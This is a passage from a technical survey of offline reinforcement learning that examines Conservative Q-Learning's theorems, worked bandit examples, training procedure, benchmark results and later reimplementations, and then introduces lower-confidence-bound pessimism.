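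This may be harmless for choosing actions, since a learner that sends $Q(C)$ towards minus infinity never picks C, which is roughly the method's purpose. Kumar and colleagues also note that one can clip the values to between $-2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of a reward. But the theorems concern finite quantities that contain $1/\hat\pi_\beta$, and these are undefined for a policy that ever takes C.

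The assumption applies only to actions at recorded states, so it is weaker than full coverage. The difference matters less with unlimited data. If the behaviour policy gives every action some probability at every state it visits, it can reach any state that any policy can reach, and its data eventually cover all of them. The concentrability coefficient may still be very large. For example, if only one of two actions leads onwards at each of twenty steps, a random behaviour policy reaches the end about once in a million attempts.

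A learned policy may reach states that a finite dataset doesn't contain. Kumar and colleagues' bounds include a term for sampling error that shrinks as the number of records for a state-action pair grows. For a pair with no records, they set this term to at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and no true value exceeds half of that. The bound is therefore too loose to be informative if the policy is likely to reach unrecorded pairs soon.

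Even the assumption about actions fails in most of the problems CQL was built for. A robot's recorded states almost never recur, so each appears with only one action, and $\hat\pi_\beta=0$ for every other action. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Kumar and colleagues, pointed out that this always happens with continuous actions, and that CQL then depends on how the Q-function generalises. Other methods depend on an estimate of the behaviour policy, and the reviewer did not think it obvious that relying on generalisation was better.

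Generalisation supplies the missing minimum, but it can also distort the estimates for recorded actions. Let A, B and C be doses of 1, 2 and 3 mg, and suppose the learner fits a straight line through the values, so that $Q(C)=2Q(B)-Q(A)$. Fitted to the recorded means, the line gives 0.7 for C. If C alone is penalised, with $\alpha=0.01$, the squared errors at A and B keep the line from falling without limit, and the estimates settle at 0.5225 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.4975 for C. C no longer has the highest estimate, but lowering it also lowered B, which now ranks below A.

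Kumar and colleagues extend their bound on a policy's value to linear models like this one, provided the features of the recorded pairs vary in every direction, which is again a form of coverage. They also extend it to neural networks under a linear approximation, with one small gradient step per round. These results don't bound how many records the method needs. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gave the first such bound for CQL beyond the tabular case.

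### Two lower bounds

Theorem 3.1 concerns the version with only the lowering term. For a fixed policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate that the updates converge to satisfies, at every recorded state,

$$\hat Q^\pi\;\le\;Q^\pi+G^\pi\Big(e-\alpha\,\frac{\mu}{\hat\pi_\beta}\Big),\qquad e(s,a)=\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{C_{r,T,\delta}}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

The matrix $G^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ gives the discounted sum of a quantity over all the state-action pairs that $\pi$ goes on to visit. The count $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of a pair, and the constant $C_{r,T,\delta}$ accounts for randomness in rewards and transitions and grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. The error $e$ is the most that chance in the data can inflate a single update, and the term with $\alpha$ is the penalty. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the error, every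 estimated Q-value is at or below the true one.

Theorem 3.2 concerns the full objective with $\mu=\pi$, and bounds only the policy's value at each recorded state:

$$\hat V^\pi\;\le\;V^\pi+G^\pi\Big(e-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi_\beta}-1\Big]\Big).$$

Here $G^\pi$ sums over states, and $e$ depends on the number of records at a state instead of at a state-action pair. The averaged penalty is never negative, as the algebra below shows. No such bound can hold for each action separately, since CQL's estimate for A in the table above was too high. If the bandit's decision repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, the shortfall of 0.056 per decision adds up to 0.56, so the estimated value is 4.94, compared with 5.5 from the recorded means.

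In both theorems, if the learner knew the exact Bellman update, any positive $\alpha$ would do, and the $\alpha$ required falls as records accumulate.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the subtracted mean uses any distribution $\nu$ other than the data's own action distribution $\hat\pi_\beta$, some policy gets a negative penalty and its value may be overestimated. The penalty is most negative for the policy halfway between $\nu$ and $\hat\pi_\beta$. With $\nu=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ in the bandit, that policy is $(0.65,\,0.35,\,0)$, and at $\alpha=0.1$ its estimated value is 0.014 above the recorded one.

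The required size of $\alpha$ is a weak point. For Theorem 3.2 it is the sampling error divided by $\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\hat\pi_\beta-1]$. This divisor is zero when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi_\beta$, so $\alpha$ would have to be infinite. A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper raised this, and added that the dependence on $\pi$ is a serious problem once the learner is optimising $\pi$ as well as evaluating it. Another reviewer remarked that the theoretical values of $\alpha$ were large multiples of the highest possible Q-value.

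### When the policy moves

In the full algorithm, $\mu$ is the distribution proportional to $e^{Q}$, and the policy being trained only follows it approximately. Theorem 3.3 bounds how far the two may differ. Write $\pi_Q$ for the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat Q^k}$, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between $\pi_Q$ and the new policy, that is, on the probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. The new policy's estimated value stays below its true value if, at each state,

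$$\mathbb E_{\pi_Q}\Big[\frac{\pi_Q}{\hat\pi_\beta}-1\Big]\;\ge\;\varepsilon\cdot\max_a\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The left side is how much the policy's value would be underestimated if the policy matched $\pi_Q$ exactly. The right side is the most that a mismatch with $\pi_Q$ can reduce that underestimation. Kumar and colleagues state this theorem for the case with no sampling error.

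Suppose $\pi_Q$ is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. The left side is 0.5625 and the largest ratio is $0.5/0.2=2.5$, so the policy may differ from $\pi_Q$ by up to 0.225. A policy that always takes A differs by 0.5. At $\alpha=0.1$, its estimated value is CQL's estimate for A, 0.5375, which is above the recorded 0.5. The penalty applied to actions this policy does not take. The condition is therefore described as requiring a slow policy, meaning one that stays close to the values it was last trained on.

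Theorem 3.4 shows that, for large enough $\alpha$, the mean value of the data's actions minus the mean value of actions drawn from $\mu$ is greater under CQL's estimates than under those of the same procedure without a penalty. This is because the penalty in the update averages zero over the data's actions and a positive number over $\mu$. A large enough $\alpha$ is needed because errors inherited from earlier rounds can have the opposite effect.

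In the running example, the data's actions have a mean recorded reward of 0.52 and the even split of A and B has 0.55, a gap of −0.03. Under CQL's estimates the data's actions still average 0.52 but the even split averages 0.494, so the gap becomes +0.026 and the ranking reverses. This protects the learner when the high estimate of $\mu$'s actions is an error, but hurts it when, as here, the evidence favours those actions. A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper thought gap expansion was probably the strongest of the first four theorems, but found it hard to judge without an argument connecting it to performance.

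There is at least evidence that the effect occurs in deep networks. On expert data from the one-legged Hopper, Kumar and colleagues compared the best Q-value among randomly drawn actions with the Q-value of the recorded action. The best random action had the higher Q-value under BEAR, by a margin that grew during training, while the recorded action usually had the higher Q-value under CQL.

### What the penalty amounts to

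The first version of the conservative Q-learning paper that reviewers saw had no result about the quality of the learned policy. Kumar and colleagues added Theorems 3.5 and 3.6 after the reviews, and the acceptance decision required significant changes of this kind.

Theorem 3.5 identifies what CQL optimises. Let $\hat M$ be the empirical decision process, in which the recorded average rewards and transition frequencies are treated as the true ones, and write $J(\pi,\hat M)$ for a policy's return in it. If the learner computes the converged estimate $\hat Q^\pi$ for each policy and picks the policy with the highest estimated value, it picks the solution of

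$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\big[D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)(s)\big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

where $d^\pi_{\hat M}$ is how often $\pi$ visits each state in $\hat M$. The proof takes one step. With $\mu=\pi$, CQL's update is ordinary policy evaluation with the reward $r$ replaced by $r-\alpha(\pi/\hat\pi_\beta-1)$, and averaging the altered reward over the policy's actions produces $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$.

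This quantity is a familiar one. Multiplying out the definition gives $\sum_a\pi^2/\hat\pi_\beta-1$. Expanding the square in

$$\sum_a\frac{(\pi-\hat\pi_\beta)^2}{\hat\pi_\beta}=\sum_a\frac{\pi^2}{\hat\pi_\beta}-2\sum_a\pi+\sum_a\hat\pi_\beta$$

gives the same thing, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The left side is the chi-squared divergence, so $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the recorded frequencies. This is why Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound. Kumar and colleagues derive the same squared form in their proof of that theorem.

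*Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) constructs a different loss, whose update subtracts $\tau\log(\pi/\hat\pi_\beta)$ instead of CQL's ratio. The penalty on the policy is then a KL divergence with weight $\tau$, where CQL's is a chi-squared divergence. The two divergences differ most for actions that are rare in the data. If a policy always takes an action with a data share of 0.2, the chi-squared divergence is 4 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the data share is 0.01, they are 99 and 4.6.

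The chi-squared divergence is also closely related to the concentrability coefficient. $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}+1$ is the average of $\pi/\hat\pi_\beta$ over the policy's own actions, while in a one-state problem $C^\pi$ is the maximum of the same ratio. For "always take B", both are 5. CQL therefore penalizes a policy for taking poorly covered actions, but less than the worst-case ratio would if the policy takes them only rarely. It does not penalize a policy for visiting states that are scarce in the data.

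For the bandit the penalised problem has a simple solution. Each action's data share is multiplied by one plus its advantage over the average recorded reward, divided by $2\alpha$:

$$\pi(a)=\hat\pi_\beta(a)\Big(1+\frac{\hat r(a)-0.52}{2\alpha}\Big),$$

as long as no probability comes out negative. With $\alpha=0.1$ the result is $(0.72,\,0.28,\,0)$. Its recorded return is 0.528, against 0.52 for the data, so the method moves a little way towards B and stops. With $\alpha=0.01$ the policy takes B every time and the recorded return is 0.6.

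A single lucky record makes $\alpha$ harder to choose. Suppose the data also includes one record of C with a reward of 1, the case that misleads BCQ's tabular rule. With $\alpha=0.1$, CQL gives C a probability of about 3%, so if C's reward is usually 0, the mistake lowers the average reward by roughly 0.02 per decision. With $\alpha=0.01$, CQL gives C about 24% because of that one record.

The penalty depends on shares of the data, so a 20% share has the same effect whether it represents 20 records or 200,000. At a fixed $\alpha$, the policy stays at $(0.72,\,0.28,\,0)$ no matter how strong the evidence is that B is better. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues describe a modification that divides by the number of records of the pair, which in the bandit is the same as dividing $\alpha$ by the size of the dataset. An $\alpha$ of 10 in the modified version is equivalent to an original $\alpha$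 of 0.1 at 100 records and 0.01 at 1,000 records, where the policy always takes B.

Using these theorems together calls for caution, partly because the practical algorithm does not solve the penalised problem exactly. If Q-learning with the log-sum-exp penalty runs on the bandit with $\alpha=0.1$, the values settle at about 0.535 for A and 0.460 for B. The greedy policy then always takes A and earns 0.5, less than the average reward in the data. It does the same for any $\alpha$ above about 0.053.

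The other caution is the reviewer's point that $\alpha$ and $\pi$ depend on each other. For the policy that solves the penalised problem, the total penalty $\alpha D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is largest at $\alpha=0.01$, where it is 0.04. Above that, the penalty shrinks because the policy moves closer to the data. With 100 records, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, allows an error of at least 0.18 in the policy's value at 95% confidence. So no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition for a lower bound on the value of the policy CQL would choose here. Meeting it would take about 5,800 records if the recorded means stayed the same.

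### Improvement over the behaviour policy

Theorem 3.6 is the result most relevant to anyone who wants to deploy the policy. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ be the solution of the penalised problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its return in the real environment satisfies $J(\pi_{\mathrm{CQL}})\ge J(\hat\pi_\beta)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=2K\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\mathrm{CQL}}}_{\hat M}}\Big[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|}{|\mathcal D(s)|}}\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)+1}\Big]-\Big(J(\pi_{\mathrm{CQL}},\hat M)-J(\hat\pi_\beta,\hat M)\Big).$$

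The factor $K$ combines the errors in rewards and in transitions:

$$K=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(C_{r,\delta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,C_{T,\delta}\,R_{\max}\Big).$$

The parts of the bound have separate origins:

- $C_{r,\delta}$ measures how noisy the recorded rewards are. Reward errors add up over the effective horizon, hence one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- $C_{T,\delta}$ measures how far the recorded transition frequencies may be from the true ones. A wrong transition also puts the policy in the wrong place for all later steps, which brings in a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
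- $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal D(s)|$ the number of records at state $s$. Records spread over more actions leave fewer for each one.
- $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{CQL}}+1}$ grows as the policy shifts towards rarely recorded actions, where the estimates are worst.
- The factor 2 is there because the proof compares the real and empirical returns of two policies, the learned one and the behaviour policy.
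- The subtracted bracket is the improvement in the empirical process. It is at least $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}$ times the average $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$, because otherwise the behaviour policy, which pays no penalty, would have been the better solution.

The bound again depends on coverage through $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$, which is infinite if the policy takes an unrecorded action, and through $|\mathcal D(s)|$, the number of records at state $s$. Because the expectation is over the states the learned policy visits in the empirical process, the bound doesn't need many records at states that this policy avoids.

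If the subtracted improvement exceeds the sampling error, $\zeta$ is negative and the policy is better than the behaviour policy with high probability. How often that happens depends on the constants. The bandit has no transitions to estimate, and removing action C leaves two actions and satisfies the coverage assumption. Hoeffding's inequality gives $C_{r,\delta}\approx1.36$ for a single mean at 95% confidence. For the policy with $\alpha=0.1$, the sampling error is 0.39 and the improvement is 0.008, so $\zeta\approx0.38$. The theorem guarantees only that the policy earns at most 0.38 less than the behaviour policy, which earns about 0.52.

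With the same recorded means, the dataset would need about 240,000 records for $\zeta$ to reach zero, or about 11,500 with $\alpha=0.01$. The less conservative setting needs fewer records because its improvement is ten times as large, while its sampling error is only about twice as large. The requirements are high partly because the proof bounds the error of each policy separately and adds the two. The formula therefore gives a positive $\zeta$ even when the policy is identical to the recorded behaviour and cannot perform worse than it. Kumar and colleagues compare their bound with the one for SPIBB and find a similar dependence on the horizon and the number of records.

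### No promise of near-optimality

Theorem 3.6 compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy, and none of the six theorems compares it with the best policy or any other policy the data cover. One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues compared the paper with older theory, which shows that if every estimated reward and transition is accurate to within some error, ordinary dynamic programming on the estimated model already gives a near-optimal policy, with a loss proportional to that error. CQL's assumption ideally requires many records of every action at every state, which is close to the condition under which a learner doesn't need CQL.

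CQL can still learn a poor policy when its coverage assumption holds, as a modified version of the bandit shows. In this version, the behaviour policy takes A 79% of the time, B 20% and C 1%, C's reward is always 1, and the number of records grows without limit. Sampling error then disappears, and every theorem applies with any positive $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy that solves the penalised problem chooses C 3.4% of the time. It earns 0.544, compared with 0.525 for the behaviour policy and 1 for the best policy.

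The theorems allow $\alpha$ to shrink as the records accumulate, which would close this gap. This would work because a hundredth of the data shows C, and fitted Q-iteration without any penalty would find C from the same records.

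## 2020 onward: how CQL is trained and how it performed

Kumar and colleagues implemented CQL by adding about 20 lines of code to existing algorithms. For continuous actions they started from soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a Q-network and a separate policy network. For Atari games they started from QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the distribution of returns instead of only the mean.

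### The training loop

The actor-critic version alternates between two updates. In the robot experiments it ran for a million gradient steps.

1. Draw a batch of records and take a gradient step on the CQL($\mathcal H$) objective. The targets use an action that the current policy picks in the next state.
2. Take a gradient step on the policy that raises $\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ at recorded states. The logarithm comes from SAC and keeps the policy spread over several actions.

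The discrete version has no policy network. Its targets take the maximum over actions, and the finished agent acts greedily.

With a handful of discrete actions, the log-sum-exp in the penalty is an exact sum. With continuous actions it becomes an integral over all possible actions, which CQL estimates from $N=10$ actions drawn uniformly at random and 10 drawn from the current policy:

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\approx\log\Big(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\mathrm{Unif}}\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\mathrm{Unif}(a_i)}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\pi}\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\pi(a_i\mid s)}\Big).$$

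The divisions are importance weights. An action that the sampler rarely draws represents a larger part of the action space, so it gets more weight. Samples from the policy tend to have high estimated values, and the uniform samples include actions the policy currently rarely selects.

The weights become unreliable when an action has many dimensions. Suppose a policy controls the 24 joints of a robotic hand independently, and for each joint its density is 1.5 times as high at one sampled action as at another. The two weights differ by a factor of about 17,000, and a single sample can determine the estimate. CQL($\rho$) avoids the weights, which is why it trained more stably on the hand.

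The sampling also slows training. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports 38.2 seconds per thousand gradient steps for CQL and 21.4 for SAC on the same machine.

CQL also keeps SAC's pair of Q-networks and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This is a second source of pessimism, which the theorems do not cover, and it is not always reliable. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that when an ensemble of networks shares one lowered target, the final estimate can be higher than it would be with no pessimism.

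### Why the policy learns slowly

Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-network's, citing Theorem 3.3. For a fixed Q-function, the policy that maximises the objective in step 2 is $\pi_Q$, the distribution proportional to $e^Q$. The theorem's lower bound requires the policy to stay close to $\pi_Q$. When the policy changes in small steps, the Q-network can lower the values of actions that have become more likely before the policy shifts much further towards them.

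Using a small policy learning rate is a rule of thumb and does not enforce the theorem's condition. The training loop never measures the distance between the policy and $\pi_Q$, and a slow policy can also fall behind a Q-function that is changing quickly. In preliminary runs, a rate of 0.00003 did well on almost all datasets. A rate of 0.0001 was better on some, including one from Hopper, but did badly on human demonstrations.

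### Setting α

A fixed $\alpha$ is hard to carry over between problems because its effect depends on the units of the reward. In the penalised bandit problem, the policy's probabilities depend on reward differences divided by $2\alpha$, so multiplying every reward by 100 is equivalent to dividing $\alpha$ by 100. In the simulated robot experiments that used a fixed $\alpha$, Kumar and colleagues set it to 5.0. In the bandit, that value would give the policy probabilities $(0.798,\,0.202,\,0)$, almost exactly the recorded behaviour.

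Their main robot results instead use a version that adjusts $\alpha$ during training. It replaces the fixed weight with a budget $\kappa$ for the penalty:

$$\min_Q\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]-\kappa\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q-\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k\big)^2\Big].$$

If the penalty exceeds $\kappa$, $\alpha$ rises and pushes the values of unsupported actions down harder. If the penalty is below $\kappa$, $\alpha$ falls towards zero.

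The budget $\kappa$ also has units. In the bandit, the network that outputs 0.9 for the unrecorded action C has a penalty of 1.26, so with $\kappa=5$, $\alpha$ would fall to zero and the learner would choose C. With $\kappa=0.4$, $\alpha$ would rise without end, because the bandit's penalty can never drop below 0.50, the entropy of the recorded actions.

Kumar and colleagues found that with $\kappa=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes reached the millions and the estimated values fell to around minus a million. With $\kappa=10$ on datasets containing human demonstrations, some estimates diverged to more than a million. They chose $\kappa=10$ for the walking robots and $\kappa=5$ for the hand and a kitchen task, based on the predicted values and without running any policy.

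The automatic version helped most in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. On one medium maze dataset, the robot reached the goal in 53% of attempts with the automatic version and 21% with $\alpha=5.0$. On a large maze dataset, the rates were 15% and 2%. The difference was usually small on the walking robots.

For Atari, Kumar and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1.0 when the dataset was a tenth of an online agent's experience and at 4.0 when it was a hundredth. The increase agrees with the theorems, in which a smaller dataset requires a larger $\alpha$.

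### The 2020 scores

Most of the original experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2020. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained online scores 100. The CQL scores are averages over four random seeds, and the other methods' scores on the walking robots came from the D4RL report.

The datasets are named for the policies that generated them. A "medium" policy is partly trained and performs about a third as well as the expert, and "mixed" data contain all the experience an agent collected while training to that level. "Medium-expert" and "random-expert" data combine records from two policies. In the pen task, the "cloned" data are half human demonstrations and half records from a policy that imitates them.

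| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Best of SAC, BEAR and BRAC | CQL($\mathcal H$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random-expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random-expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| AntMaze, medium | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
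| AntMaze, large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Pen, cloned | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

When a single policy had produced the data, CQL performed about as well as the best earlier method. Its large gains came from datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. In the random-expert data, behaviour cloning imitates both the expert's actions and the random ones because it does not use the rewards, which distinguish them. These datasets also cover a good policy well. If half of the records come from the expert, the expert's concentrability coefficient is at most 2, however poor the other half is.

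AntMaze tests whether the learner can join useful pieces of routes from its datasets, much like the two-step example in which no recorded sequence contained both right actions. The choice of penalty made a large difference here. On the medium maze, CQL($\mathcal H$) scored 61.2, while CQL($\rho$), the more stable variant on the robotic hand, scored 4.6.

CQL did no better than behaviour cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data and did worse on the cloned pen data.

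The Atari experiments compared CQL with two other methods on varying amounts of data from the training run of an online DQN agent. The other methods were QR-DQN without the penalty and REM, which trains random mixtures of several Q-networks. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert and 61.1 on Breakout, while the next-best scores were 384 and 11.0. With 10%, CQL's lead on Q\*bert shrank to 13,856 against 8,624, and it fell slightly behind on Seaquest and Asterix. This fits the theory, since the penalty has less to correct when there is more data.

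Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the learned values stayed below the true ones. On three Hopper datasets, they compared the average value each method predicted for its policy with the discounted return the policy earned.

| Predicted minus true value | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL($\mathcal H$) | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL with only the lowering term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
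| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Minimum of 20 Q-networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Only the two CQL versions kept their estimates below the true values, and the full objective's estimates were much closer to those values than the estimates from the lowering term alone. The full objective also produced better policies, with an undiscounted return of 1,866 against 1,028 on the medium data. The check is useful because the theorems' coverage assumption fails for this robot. But it was done on only one robot, and CQL's estimates diverged with $\kappa=10$ on human data.

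### Reimplementations

Other groups soon ran CQL themselves, each using four seeds. An and colleagues ran it for their own comparison, and Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) built *CORL*, a library with single-file implementations of CQL and nine other methods.

| CQL's score | Kumar and colleagues | An and colleagues | Tarasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.4 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
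| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 62.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 48.6 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 37.5 | 35.2 | 13.7 |
| Pen, cloned | 39.2 | 27.2 | 1.0 |

These are not clean replications, because the D4RL datasets were revised in the meantime. The revision probably explains part of the improvement on the walking robots. Behaviour cloning's score on Hopper's medium-expert data also fell to about half its 2020 level, with 53.9 for An and colleagues and 52.3 for Tarasov and colleagues, so the original "no gain" result did not last. The medium maze result stayed similar, at 65.8 in the CORL runs.

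An and colleagues could not fully reproduce CQL's 2020 scores on the robotic hand tasks. In the CORL runs, CQL averaged 2.5 over the eight hand datasets of human and cloned data, against 16.1 for behaviour cloning. Tarasov and colleagues reported that the original settings did worse than claimed on most tasks and called CQL "extremely sensitive" to its hyperparameters, citing earlier observations by An and colleagues and by Ghasemipour and colleagues. They had to tune it separately for each group of tasks. AntMaze needed five hidden layers in the Q-network, a depth that hurt performance on other tasks. Settings from a reference implementation in JAX sometimes failed on the hand tasks when they ran them in PyTorch, a different deep learning framework.

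Averaged over all 30 datasets, CQL scored 37.6 and behaviour cloning 38.0. Cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns scored 43.1, and the best method in the library, ReBRAC, scored 76.0. The average is unfavourable to CQL because 12 of the 30 datasets involve the hand, and four of those contain only expert data. CQL still clearly beat plain cloning on the walking robots (78.3 to 50.4) and in AntMaze (50.7 to 17.2), but by then several newer methods scored higher on both.

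Those figures describe the policy at the end of training. Tarasov and colleagues also recorded the best score at any point in each run. By that measure, CQL's score on the human pen data rose from 13.7 to 58.9, and its average over the 30 datasets rose from 37.6 to 55.8. Some of this increase comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which raises any method's average, and behaviour cloning's rose to 51.3. The rest suggests that CQL often finds a better policy and then loses it with further training. Choosing when to stop by running the policies would require the interaction with the environment that offline learning is meant to avoid.

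### Tuning without running the policy

In supervised learning, the standard remedy for this problem is to hold back some data and stop training when the error on it starts to rise. Offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent measure for a policy's return. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes tracking the average Q-value of the recorded actions, the Bellman error and the CQL penalty instead.

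When CQL overfits, the average Q-value first rises and then falls. It rises early in training as Bellman updates carry rewards back to earlier states. Later, the penalty pushes down the values of all the actions the policy might prefer, until the recorded actions have the highest values at each state. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, and the lower values enter the Bellman targets. The recommended policy is the one saved when the average Q-value peaked.

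Underfitting shows up as a large Bellman error or a large penalty. One way to judge whether either is large is to train a bigger network and see whether it falls. Another, for the Bellman error, is to multiply it by the effective horizon and compare the result with the range of possible returns. In a simulated task with up to 35 kinds of object, Bellman errors of 1 to 2 over a horizon of 30 implied value errors of 30 to 60, while the returns of any two policies could differ by at most 30. Combining a larger policy network with a regulariser that stops the Q-network from representing successive states too similarly improved the result.

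The workflow covers $\alpha$ last. If the Q-values keep falling after the network is regularised, $\alpha$ is probably too large. If the penalty stays high even with a bigger network, $\alpha$ is probably too small. The default of 1.0 worked in all the main experiments, but Kumar, Singh and their co-authors expected tuning to matter more for very diverse data and for data from a narrow expert policy.

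They tested the workflow on real robot arms that learned from camera images, with a reward only for success. On two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, standard CQL trained on 100 recorded trajectories per task failed all 12 trials on each. The three numbers indicated underfitting, and a deeper policy network succeeded in 9 and 8 of the 12 trials. On a pick-and-place task, the data came from a scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time, and the Q-values rose and then fell during training. The policy that the rule selected, just after the peak, succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while later policies succeeded in 2 to 4. With a regulariser against overfitting, the choice of checkpoint mattered less, and three of the four checkpoints tested had 7 or 8 successes. The number of trials is small, but the difference between 0 and 17 successes in 24 attempts is too large to attribute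 to chance.

### Where CQL stands in 2026

CQL is now used mostly as a baseline and a starting point for new methods. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, treat CQL as representative of value-regularisation methods and build on it for the same D4RL benchmark. They replace the single $\alpha$ with one for each data point, which grows as the policy's action moves away from the data. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also start from CQL's objective but change the targets. One of their aims is to reduce CQL's sensitivity to $\alpha$. They report better scores than CQL and other single-step methods.

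The usual way to set $\alpha$ has not changed much in six years. *Generalization in offline RL (2026)* tuned its CQL baseline with a grid search over three learning rates, three batch sizes and $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 5 and 10, running five seeds for each of the 27 combinations. It chose among them by performance in training and validation environments, which a hospital, for example, could not measure without trying the candidate policies on patients.

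## 2021: guarantees from data that cover one good policy

CQL's theorems compare the learned policy only with the behaviour policy, but a learner whose data are half expert and half random should come close to the expert. Within a year of CQL, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, and Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner can nearly match a good policy if the data cover what that policy does, even if they cover everything else badly. Both groups subtract from each estimated value a penalty for its uncertainty.

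### The best-looking action

Without a penalty, the learner can fail even when most of the data comes from the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best action always earns 0.5, while every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the best action 91% of the time and spreads the other 9% over a thousand alternatives. In 1,000 records, about 90 are of alternatives, nearly all of which appear only once. An action with a single record has a recorded mean of 0 or 1. The chance that all 90 of these records are 0 is below one in a hundred billion, so the highest recorded mean almost certainly belongs to an alternative. A learner that picks it earns 0.25 on average instead of 0.5.

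Their Proposition 1 generalizes this. For any number of records from 500 up, there is a bandit with $C^*\le1.1$ in which choosing the action with the highest recorded mean loses almost 0.3 on average. Collecting more records doesn't remove the problem, because it occurs in some bandit at every larger dataset size.

Jin and colleagues call the cause spurious correlation. Each action's recorded mean is an unbiased estimate of its true mean, but the learner picks an action because its estimate is high, and estimates are often high by chance. Since the choice and the error depend on the same data, the chosen action's error does not average out to zero.

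### A proof for one state

Lower-confidence-bound learning (LCB) ranks each action by its recorded mean $\hat r(a)$ minus a penalty $b(a)$ and picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $N(a)$ records of action $a$, the penalty is

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

An action without records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality and guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every recorded mean lies within $b(a)$ of the true mean $r(a)$. When that holds, any action $a$ satisfies

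$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised estimate. The learner therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ against action $a$, a bound that depends only on how well the data cover $a$.

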